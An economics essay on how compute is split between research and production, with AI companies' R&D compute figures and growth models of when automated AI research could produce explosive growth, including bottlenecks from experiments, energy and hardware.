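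The private return to research is what a firm earns on its own research spending, and the social return also includes the effects on everyone else. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated both for US firms between 1981 and 2001. This is difficult because one firm's research can help another firm by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers. They separated the two effects by measuring how similar firms were in the technologies they patented and, separately, in the products they sold. Some pairs of firms use similar technology but sell to different customers, so one can learn from the other without losing sales to it.

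They found a social return of about 55 percent and a private return of about 21 percent, so the benefits to other firms outweighed the lost sales. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen used later data in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019) and estimated a social return of about 58 percent and a private return of about 14 percent.

These ratios give a rough idea of how far the share of compute that a market gives to research might fall below the planner's. In the example, the planner gives research 30 units of compute for every 100 in production. If firms valued research at 21/55 of its social value, they would give it 11.6 units, or 10 percent of all compute. With the later estimates, research would get 7 percent.

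Estimates of the return to research that use firm-level data capture little of how today's discoveries affect research decades later. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1998) used a growth model to work out what they omit, and concluded that the estimates are a lower bound. Even with a cautious return of about 30 percent, they found that the United States should spend at least two to four times as much on research. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000), they built a model with spillovers, duplication and the loss of rivals' profits, and found that firms nearly always did too little research. The exceptions combined strong duplication with a high interest rate. This is a reason for caution here, because fast growth raises the interest rate in Restrepo's model.

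Benjamin Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the return to research from economy-wide totals rather than firm data. If each year's research costs 2.7 percent of output and permanently raises output per person by 1.8 percent, then at a discount rate of 5 percent the gain is worth 1.8/5, or 36 percent of a year's output, about 13 times the cost. After allowing for delays and other investments that contribute to growth, they still found a benefit of at least $4 per dollar on conservative assumptions. But this is an average over all research, and an additional dollar could achieve much less if it paid for work that others were already doing.

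All of these estimates are based on research done by people. AI could worsen duplication if it makes hypotheses very easy to generate. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect laboratory time and money to become the scarce resources, with AI agents at many institutions competing for them. They propose markets in which agents would pay for data and for one another's contributions. Such markets could also put a price on negative results. Firms now have little reason to share these results, even though doing so would save others from repeating failed experiments.

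### How AI companies split their compute

AI companies use compute to develop models and to run them for customers (inference). The table shows how much they spent on each. The R&D column includes training and experiments.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $9 billion | roughly the same | about 50% |
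| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai are the most reliable, because Epoch AI took them from documents both published when they went public. The Anthropic figures come from press reports. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from reports of documents it showed investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. They also leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, which makes the R&D share look higher. The $9 billion for 2025 is also a projection, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly that year.

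Anthropic's 2026 filing for its stock-market listing gives a more recent split. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The split may have changed since, because total compute spending has risen so quickly. Compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or 48 percent of revenue (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

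AI companies use most of their R&D compute for work other than training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took about 10 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, models that the companies never released and other research.

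This pattern may be evidence of spillovers. If most of the cost is in finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can build a similar model for much less. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train on them. MiniMax's high share for final training would fit a company that copies instead of experimenting, but Z.ai also trails the leading companies and its share is close to OpenAI's. Most of the gap between MiniMax's share and the other companies' also disappears when its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain, are excluded.

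The same figures are equally consistent with duplicated research, since competing laboratories keep their results secret and probably run many of the same experiments. Nobody can tell from spending data alone whether AI companies do too much research on AI or too little.

### Research on AI and research in other sciences

These R&D shares are two to four times the planner's 23 percent, but they mostly cover research on AI itself, which lowers α in Restrepo's model. The science share λ covers only research that raises Z, such as work on materials or medicines. AI companies do some of this research too, such as Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The published figures do not separate such projects from work on AI.

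The difference in scale between AI research and other sciences is already large. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D, including salaries, in the first half of 2026. That was more than any of the seven large drug companies, including Merck, Eli Lilly and Pfizer, in a comparison by the trade publication R&D World. Drug companies also spend much of their budgets on clinical trials rather than compute.

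Public science programmes have much less compute than the leading AI companies. JUPITER, a European supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100, the chip analysts use as a standard unit. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used half of them for R&D, its research had about 36 times as much compute as JUPITER.

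Governments are planning larger machines. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It would have as much computing power as more than 200,000 H100s, or about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025. But public supercomputers also run conventional simulations and train AI models, so AI systems doing other sciences would get only part of this capacity.

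The low public share matters because publicly funded research seems to have especially large spillovers. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates returns of 150 to 300 percent on US government research outside defense since the Second World War. That estimate is for research spending overall, though, and spending on compute alone may not bring the same return.

### Training against running

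*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from Epoch AI, also has a planner who divides compute, in this case between training AI systems and running them. Like Restrepo's planner, this one weighs present against future consumption, but it must also decide how much to save and how much to invest in chips, hardware and software research, and ordinary capital. Better software lets each chip accomplish more, so the model tracks "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the quality of the algorithms.

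Training compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do. Running compute determines how much of that work it does, which is in effect the number of digital workers. If too little compute goes to training, many digital workers crowd into a few tasks, and if too little goes to running AI, it does very little work even though it could do almost any job. As with the split between science and production, the best division is the one where an additional unit of compute is worth the same in both uses. The resulting output then pays for more chips and research.

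Training resembles science in that a developer trains a system once and can then run any number of copies. In these models, however, more training has no further tasks to add once AI can do every task, whereas research can go on raising Z.

*GATE* leaves out technological progress outside AI, so its planner cannot use compute to improve medicines or materials. Restrepo's planner can use compute this way but never has to train anything, because the model takes the final values of α as given. The table shows how each model would treat the same activities.

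| Use of compute | In *GATE* | In Restrepo's model |
|---|---|---|
| Training an AI system | Training | Not included |
| Running it to design a medicine | Running, with no effect on technology | Science |
| Running it to answer a shop's customers | Running | Production |

A company's split of compute between R&D and customers therefore doesn't match either model's. It is closer to *GATE*'s, but *GATE* treats algorithm research as a separate investment, while companies count compute for experiments and training together.

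*GATE* can represent spillovers through an optional "myopic" planner, who ignores part of the benefit of AI research and so invests too little in it. This setting covers only benefits to others, so it cannot represent a wasteful race.

### The research hidden in customers' use

No public data show how much of the compute for running AI systems goes to research. If a chemist uses a model to plan an experiment and a shop uses it to answer complaints, the AI company records both as serving customers, although in Restrepo's terms the first is science and the second is production. Half of OpenAI's compute served customers in 2025, and research in sciences other than AI could have used anywhere from almost none of that half to a large part of it. Research by AI systems inside the companies is equally hard to measure, because the R&D total combines it with training and experiments.

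Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if all five used 60 percent of their compute for R&D, this would be less than 30 percent of the world total. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies, whose customers may include drug developers and universities as well as banks and shops.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of λ, which is a share of computations. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, because jobs fail and researchers need time between them. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer computations, so spending figures probably overstate the share of computations used for research.

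The closest thing to a direct measure of the compute used for science is Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by type of work. In September 2025 it classified about 7 percent of them as scientific. If these conversations used 7 percent of the compute that served customers, they accounted for about 3 percent of Anthropic's total compute in 2025, compared with 60 percent for R&D. But their share of compute could differ from their share of conversations, because a single long research task can use more compute than thousands of short questions.

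## When growth pays for more compute

Restrepo's model takes the growth of compute as given, which is why output growth settles at a steady rate. But companies buy chips and data centres with money they earn or borrow, so a richer economy can afford more of them. More compute improves technology, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more compute. If this feedback loop is strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research, growth becomes explosive.

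### A test for explosive growth

Suppose that the economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on new compute, so that

yearly increase in Q = s × Z × Q^θ

The constant s reflects the fraction of output that people invest and the cost of a unit of compute. The exponent θ measures how well compute can substitute for scarce inputs in making more compute. If computers and the machines they control can do every step, from mining ore to building power stations, θ is 1, so twice as much compute can make twice as much new compute each year with the same technology. If making compute also takes something in fixed supply, such as land, θ is lower. A fixed input that always accounts for 5 percent of the cost gives a θ of 0.95. The equation ignores the wearing out of chips, which matters less and less if growth keeps accelerating.

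Now suppose that compute doubles. Technology eventually becomes 2^(1/β) times as high, because research is cumulative and ideas get harder to find. The yearly addition to compute becomes 2^(θ + 1/β) times as large. If that exponent is above 1, the addition more than doubles, so compute grows by a larger percentage than before. This gives the test:

- If θ + 1/β is above 1, growth explodes.
- If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
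- If it is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero.

The growth rates lead to the same result. As before, the growth rate of g_Z is g_Q − β × g_Z. Dividing the equation for new compute by Q gives g_Q = s × Z × Q^(θ−1), so the growth rate of g_Q is g_Z − (1 − θ) × g_Q. For both rates to stay constant, g_Q must equal β × g_Z and g_Z must equal (1 − θ) × g_Q. Both hold only if β × (1 − θ) = 1, which is the same as θ + 1/β = 1.

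With θ = 1, growth explodes for any β, however quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 3, growth explodes only if θ exceeds 2/3, and with β = 10 only if θ exceeds 0.9. If researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, the threshold for θ changes from 1 − 1/β to 1 − p/β.

The three economies in the table start on Restrepo's path with β = 3, where compute grows by 20 percent a year and technology by 6.7 percent. Each economy then pays for its compute out of output, with s and the science share held constant.

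| Years | Output growth if θ = 0.5 | Output growth if θ = 2/3 | Output growth if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 5 | 23.8% | 26.7% | 36% |
| 10 | 21.4% | 26.7% | 56% |
| 15 | 19.5% | 26.7% | 129% |
| 18 | 18.5% | 26.7% | 576% |

With θ = 1, output mathematically becomes infinite after 18.9 years. With θ = 0.7, the economy barely passes the test, and output takes about two centuries to become infinite. For decades, growth would look much like Restrepo's steady path.

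People might also invest a smaller share of output as they become richer, which would lower s. Trammell and Korinek show that this would not stop the acceleration when θ = 1 and technology keeps improving. Better technology raises the return on machines and therefore the interest rate, which equals ρ plus γ times the growth rate of consumption. If the interest rate rises without limit, consumption growth does too, unless γ also increases quickly enough as people get richer.

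### Where earlier models fit

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, studied this loop with capital in place of compute. Trammell and Korinek credit them with showing that growth can explode even if machines cannot fully replace people, as long as machines matter enough in both production and research. In the notation used here, the condition is θ + p/β > 1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* derives the same condition. With the US estimate of 0.32 for p/β, growth explodes if θ is above 0.68.

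The test also explains why automating production and automating research have different effects. If machines do only research, people still have to build the computers, so more compute does not directly help to produce more compute. θ is then zero, and growth explodes only if β is below 1. With β = 3, growth fades if the population is constant. If the population grows at the rate n, technology grows at n/2, compared with n/3 with human researchers. With population growth of 1 percent a year, automating all research would raise the long-run growth of technology from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

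If machines do only production, the 1/β term drops out because compute no longer improves technology. With θ = 1 and fixed technology, the economy is exactly at the threshold, and the number of machines grows exponentially as machines build more machines. If technology also improves at a steady rate for other reasons, the economy's growth rate rises with the level of technology, without a ceiling. This acceleration can be slow. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the growth rate takes 70 years to double.

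| Work that machines do | θ | θ + 1/β with β = 3 | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only, constant population | 0 | 0.33 | Slows towards zero |
| Production only, fixed technology | 1 | 1 (no 1/β term) | Exponential |
| Both, with fixed inputs taking 5% of costs | 0.95 | 1.28 | Explosive |
| Both, with no fixed inputs | 1 | 1.33 | Explosive |

Although growth eventually slows if only research is automated, automating research still matters because it could lead sooner to machines that automate production. Trammell and Korinek think this could make a temporary acceleration permanent. They also cite an estimate that accounts for the fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expands. Developers could avoid this decline by running copies of their most capable system, in which case the return to research, p/β, would be about 3/5 instead of 1/3, and θ would have to exceed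 only 0.4.

Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took the improvement of computers as given and reached a less extreme result. *Explosive growth from AI automation* reports that growth in this model rises from 4.3 percent a year to around 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computers improve. If technology improves at a given rate g_Z and θ is below 1, the growth rate of compute settles at g_Z/(1 − θ). When technology improves by 1 percent a year, raising θ from 1/3, about capital's present share of income, to 0.95 raises growth from 1.5 percent to 20 percent, a more than tenfold increase without an explosion.

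*Explosive growth from AI automation* also works out how cheap digital workers would have to be for rapid growth without technological progress. It uses "explosive" for growth above 30 percent a year, a weaker condition than the one used here. It estimates that an AI system as efficient as the brain would cost about $15,000 per worker for computing and electricity. At that price, growth passes 30 percent if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its output, which many countries do. The required saving rate rises to 46 percent at $50,000 per worker and 100 percent at $150,000.

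This loop may have existed for most of history, when the food supply limited the population. Better technology allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas. Kremer (1993) used a model of this kind to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years. The acceleration ended when rising incomes stopped leading to larger families. Figures for the distant past are too unreliable to show how strong the loop was. Computers could restart it, because companies can still use higher income to buy more computers.

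### Research sectors that feed one another

The equation for Z treats all research as one activity. In practice, better chips speed up research on software, and better software helps engineers design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors like these, where research and automation in one make research in the others more productive. It distinguishes this technological feedback from the economic feedback in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

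Cunningham and colleagues explain how to calculate the combined strength. The first step is to list everything that accumulates, such as technology and compute. The next is to write down, for each pair, the percentage by which the yearly addition to one rises when the stock of the other is 1 percent higher. For the simple model with β = 3 and θ = 1, these percentages are as follows.

| A 1 percent higher stock of | Change in the yearly addition to technology | Change in the yearly addition to compute |
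|---|---|---|
| Technology | −2% | +1% |
| Compute | +1% | +1% |

If technology rises by 1 percent and compute by 3.3 percent, the yearly addition to technology rises by 3.3 − 2 = 1.3 percent and the addition to compute rises by 1 + 3.3 = 4.3 percent. In percentage terms, each addition rises 1.3 times as much as its own stock, so both growth rates are higher than before. This common factor is called the dominant eigenvalue of the table, and growth explodes when it is above 1. With θ = 2/3 the factor is exactly 1, which agrees with the simpler test.

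The advantage of this method is that it works for any number of sectors. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI systems do all research on chip design and on software. The amount of research they do is proportional to the quality of the chips multiplied by the quality of the software. Growth then explodes if

1/β for chips + 1/β for software > 1

If each return is 0.6, progress in either field would fade if the other did not advance, but together the returns add up to 1.2 and growth explodes. The measured return for chip density is about 5, which would be enough for explosive growth even if software did not improve. But the historical figure may include contributions from other industries, and a better design raises computing capacity only after someone manufactures the chip.

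Davidson and colleagues also simulate the model, using values chosen to match trends in AI progress. In the simulation, software research becomes fully automated, other sectors are only 5 percent automated, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

The 5 percent can matter so much because software appears to be close to the threshold already. Cunningham and colleagues use a return to software research of 1. At that value, if AI systems did all of the research, software progress alone would be exactly at the boundary between steady and accelerating growth, and any additional feedback would make growth accelerate. If the return were 0.5, other sectors would have to contribute much more. The six-year figure is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of this return, which could plausibly be well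 below or well above 1. The six years also start from the point at which software research no longer needs people.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same condition to an AI industry that can spend its income on compute and data. They add up the strengths of three feedback loops: better algorithms produce more capable systems, which improve algorithms further; income pays for more training compute and data; and income pays for more research compute. Growth accelerates if the sum is above 1. Calculating the sum requires five further elasticities, including the effect of AI capabilities on output, for which they find little direct evidence. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

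### Better algorithms as extra compute

A company can also raise its effective compute without adding chips, by using better algorithms. Halving the compute requirement α of every task has the same effect as doubling Q. Thompson and colleagues report that improvements in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, or about threefold a year. The 45-fold gain in hardware efficiency over the same period amounts to about 1.5-fold a year.

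This feedback loop could be much faster than the one through output, because nobody has to build a factory. In Tadepalli's model of it, physical compute and the number of human researchers are both fixed, so any acceleration has to come from software. AI systems can improve in two respects:

- Efficiency is the amount of research they do per unit of compute on tasks they can already do.
- Capability is the share of research tasks that they can do at all.

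Research stays limited unless compute and the share of tasks that AI systems can do both grow. If a laboratory has a fixed amount of compute that can do nine times as much work as its human researchers, research can never exceed ten times what the people could do alone. This is true even if AI systems can do every task, because the same compute has to cover all of them. If compute is unlimited but AI systems can do only 90 percent of the tasks, the people doing the other 10 percent limit research to about 370 times what they could do without AI, assuming Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution. Each halving of the share that only people can do raises this limit about sixfold.

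Software progress accelerates only if efficiency and capability each have a return above 1. For efficiency, this means that doubling cumulative research must more than double the work done per unit of compute. For capability, it must more than double the limit set by the human tasks. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

The capability estimate is new and depends on several assumptions. Tadepalli starts from measurements by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of the longest tasks that AI models complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software rather than compute. Tadepalli then estimates how much research work consists of tasks of each length. In the central case, every doubling brings 60 percent of the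 remaining work within reach. But this figure comes from the 96 tasks in METR's test suite, which may not resemble laboratory work. The 95 percent interval for the capability return runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent, capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, since the ranges are rough and the data describe past AI development. The draws are more useful for showing that efficiency is usually the limit and the largest source of uncertainty. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

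Cunningham and colleagues explain that progress in algorithms is hard to measure because researchers usually infer it from the improvement in AI systems that growth in training compute does not account for. If they overestimate the growth in compute, they underestimate progress in algorithms, and the return to software research is higher than their figures imply. Underestimating the growth in compute has the opposite effect.

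In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the software loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They estimated that this would require AI systems to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That equals 9 percent a point over the 16 points gained since February 2025, or about 60 percent of the required strength. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' answer an overestimate, but they also expect the effect of each point to be increasing. Davidson and colleagues reach a different result because their simulation starts with software research fully automated.

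Algorithmic progress may also depend on growing compute. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and some methods help only very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the efficiency of initial training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until the developer has enough compute to use it. Automated research might then produce many better algorithms, but capabilities would stall if compute stopped growing. However, developers may have found such methods mainly because they expected to have more compute every year. If so, a shortage would lead them to look for different ones.

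Thompson and colleagues point out that algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits, after which no redesign can reduce the computation a task needs. In Restrepo's terms, α then settles at its final value. A software explosion could still greatly increase effective compute and bring the automation of production closer, but lasting growth would again depend on physical compute.

### Can the supply of compute keep up?

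Thompson and colleagues criticise Restrepo for assuming that compute grows and urge economists to model how the economy produces it. Such a model can yield much faster growth than Restrepo's, as the test shows, but also much slower growth. For many tasks that AI systems could do, they would still cost far more than people. If that cost falls too slowly, companies have no reason to buy the compute, and the stock of compute may stop growing. The test with a constant s cannot show this outcome because it assumes that people keep investing whatever the return.

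The supply of compute has grown very quickly so far. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If AI software were as efficient as a brain that performs 10^15 computations a second, the chips available in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The lowest figure Restrepo uses for the brain is ten times as high, at 10^16. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that the supply of all AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

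But most of the rapid growth in compute reflects a rising s, as investors put a larger share of output into chips, so it is not yet evidence of a strong loop through output. US spending on information-processing equipment was still below 2 percent of output in 2024, which leaves room for several more years of rapid growth. But if hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, spending must grow 2.2-fold a year for compute to grow 3.3-fold. At that rate, spending that started at 2 percent of output would equal all of output in about five years. Long before then, s would stop rising, and compute could grow only as fast as output and better hardware allowed.

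The loop between income and compute is easier to see inside the AI industry. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has about tripled each year, although most of their spending still depends on outside investors. Those investors expect future income, so the supply of compute could shrink quickly if they came to expect less. New machines also take time to build, but *Explosive growth from AI automation* finds that a delay of a few years between investing and having the machines would reduce the growth rate only slightly.

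Hardware may not keep improving at its past rate. By 2015–2018, growth in microprocessor performance had slowed to only 4 percent a year. AI chips have improved faster, but Thompson and colleagues warn that chip components are approaching the size of atoms, so each further reduction will be more difficult and expensive. In the test, this means the low β measured for chips cannot last.

Scarce materials and energy can limit θ. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 percent and find no clear rise in that share. Rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people could extract far more of them with enough energy. If the resource share stayed at 5 percent, θ could be as high as 0.95. With β = 3, the share could rise to a third before growth stopped accelerating.

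It might rise that far if resources are hard to replace. Estimates of how easily other inputs can substitute for energy are often low over short periods and much higher over long ones, because people need time to replace equipment and develop alternatives. An economy that doubles every few years leaves little time for either. θ could therefore fall as growth speeds up, and an economy that passes the test at 5 percent growth may fail it at 50 percent. If some resource remains indispensable, growth eventually depends on finding ways to use it more efficiently and slows again, though Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration first.

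Local opposition could slow data-centre construction before any shortage of materials does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion were cancelled for the same reason over three years. The $85 billion is only about a sixth of what the United States spends on information-processing equipment in one year, but opposition could increase as data centres use more land and electricity.

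Energy sets a more distant limit. The sunlight reaching the Earth's surface carries more than 5,000 times as much energy as humanity uses. Suppose that energy use rises in proportion to compute in the example with θ = 1, where output becomes infinite after 18.9 years. The economy would need all of that sunlight after about 17 years, when output was 45,000 times its starting level. If it could capture only 1 percent of the sunlight, it would reach the limit after about 12 years, when output was 140 times its starting level.

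## Research tasks that still depend on people and experiments

The formula g_Z = g_Q/β applies once computers do every research task. Until then, compute speeds up only part of the work, and the rest still needs people, laboratory instruments or patients. How much the remaining work slows growth depends on how well additional automated work can substitute for it and how quickly it shrinks.

### A constant weight for compute

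Suppose that compute and people combine in research according to

R = (λQ)^a × N^(1 − a)

where N is the number of researchers, which grows at the rate n. The exponent a is the weight of compute, the percentage by which research input rises when compute rises by 1 percent. Research input then grows at the rate a × g_Q + (1 − a) × n, and dividing by β gives the long-run growth of technology:

g_Z = (a × g_Q + (1 − a) × n) / β

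With a = 0.2, g_Q = 20 percent, n = 1 percent and β = 3, this is (4 + 0.8)/3, or 1.6 percent a year.

| Weight of compute in research | Long-run growth of technology |
|---|---|
| 0 (people only) | 0.33% |
| 0.05 | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 5.4% |
| 1 (computers only) | 6.7% |

Every extra tenth of weight adds the same 0.63 percentage points, so automating the last tasks helps no more than automating the first. If computers do all production work, output grows at g_Q + g_Z, which is 21.6 percent a year with a = 0.2 and 26.7 percent with full automation. Most of the extra output growth from research is lost, but technology still grows nearly five times as fast as with human researchers alone.

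### When one kind of work cannot make up for another

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly one, which keeps the weight of compute constant however abundant compute becomes. With a lower elasticity, the weight shrinks as compute grows. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and compute starts with a weight of 0.2. If Q and N measure compute and researchers relative to their starting levels, research input is

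R = 1 / (0.2/Q + 0.8/N)

As Q grows, the first term vanishes and R approaches 1.25 × N. Unlimited compute would therefore raise research input by a quarter, and would eventually raise technology by 7.7 percent if β = 3. Research input at first grows by 4.8 percent a year, as in the previous example, but this rate falls to 1.7 percent after ten years and 1.1 percent after twenty. Technology growth falls back towards n/β, which is 0.33 percent a year.

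Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" and calculate how much they can hold back the total. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction c of all costs, and the amount of work done on every other task stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

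(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This formula also applies to research. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) also uses cost shares to analyse automated research. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, it suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even in research. The table shows the largest possible increase in research input.

| Share of research costs that machines make free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
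|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1-fold | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 90% | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |

The formula understates the gain when automation frees people to do the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at half of all human work, which accounts for a third of US output, output would rise by just under a fifth with σ = 0.3. If the displaced workers were equally good at the other half, output would rise by almost half, which is still small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

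The evidence for a low σ comes from production rather than research. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which they treat as an upper limit on σ because it includes firms' ability to automate further tasks. They also note that the income firms earn from computers fell from about 4.3 percent of US output around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen as they became cheaper.

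### Estimates of the weight of compute

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the weights for one kind of AI-based research, using image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021. They measured how much each model improved on the standard models of its time, then related that improvement to the compute it used and the quality of its research team. To measure team quality, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' records.

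In the pooled data, a 1 percent increase in compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent more progress, and a 1 percent increase in team quality with 0.28 to 0.30 percent more. Compute accounts for 34 to 37 percent of the combined effect. With a = 0.35, technology in the example would grow by about 2.6 percent a year. Some of compute's effect may not come from research, since a larger model often scores better without any new idea.

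The weight is probably higher at AI companies now. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that compute made up at least 45 percent of its R&D spending. By contrast, Besiroglu and colleagues report that equipment and software accounted for about 6 percent of spending on academic science and engineering research in the United States in 2020. If compute replaced that equipment and had a weight of 0.06, technology would grow by only 0.7 percent a year.

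They conclude that widespread use of deep learning in research could make US productivity grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years. In their model, research equipment grows as fast as the economy that pays for it. With a constant population share in research and no separate fall in the price of chips, this means g_Q = g_Z + n. Putting that into the formula for partial automation gives

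g_Z = n / (β − a)

The benefit of a larger a now depends heavily on the difficulty parameter, β. Besiroglu and colleagues illustrate their model with β = 0.5, and at that value raising a from 0.06 to 0.35 would nearly triple growth. With β = 3, the same change raises growth by 11 percent, from 0.34 to 0.38 percent a year. Most of the difference between 0.38 and 2.6 percent comes from assuming that compute grows by 20 percent a year regardless of what the economy can afford.

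### Can AI research replace experiments with thinking?

AI systems that write code and propose ideas increase the amount of thinking in AI research, but researchers still have to test those ideas by training models. Researchers might make up for a shortage of test runs by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones. If that isn't enough, compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck even after AI systems have replaced every human researcher.

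Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from how much compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. The elasticity would be above one if a 1 percent fall in the relative price of compute led the companies to use more than 1 percent more compute per employee.

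Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers and compute, so the two looked like good substitutes. But realistic experiments need more compute as models grow, so Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate using the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking and experiments cannot replace each other at all.

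These estimates lead to very different results. Suppose thinking and experiments start with equal weights, and AI multiplies the amount of thinking by 1,000 while compute for experiments stays fixed. Research input rises about 330-fold with an elasticity of 2.58, 32-fold with an elasticity of one, and not at all with an elasticity of zero.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations of companies, and their headcounts include staff who do no research. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption, which amounts to holding the number of large-scale experiments constant, could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's breakdown of OpenAI's spending that year suggests that experiments used more compute than final training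 runs, rather than a third as much. A wrong ratio would not distort the results if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

The first estimate also has a problem. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the elasticity, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero.

When the stock of chips is fixed, whether software growth explodes could depend on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and the compute used for experiments. If the elasticity is above one, growth explodes if the return to research is high enough. If it is below one, experiments eventually limit research, and growth explodes only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off the explosion.

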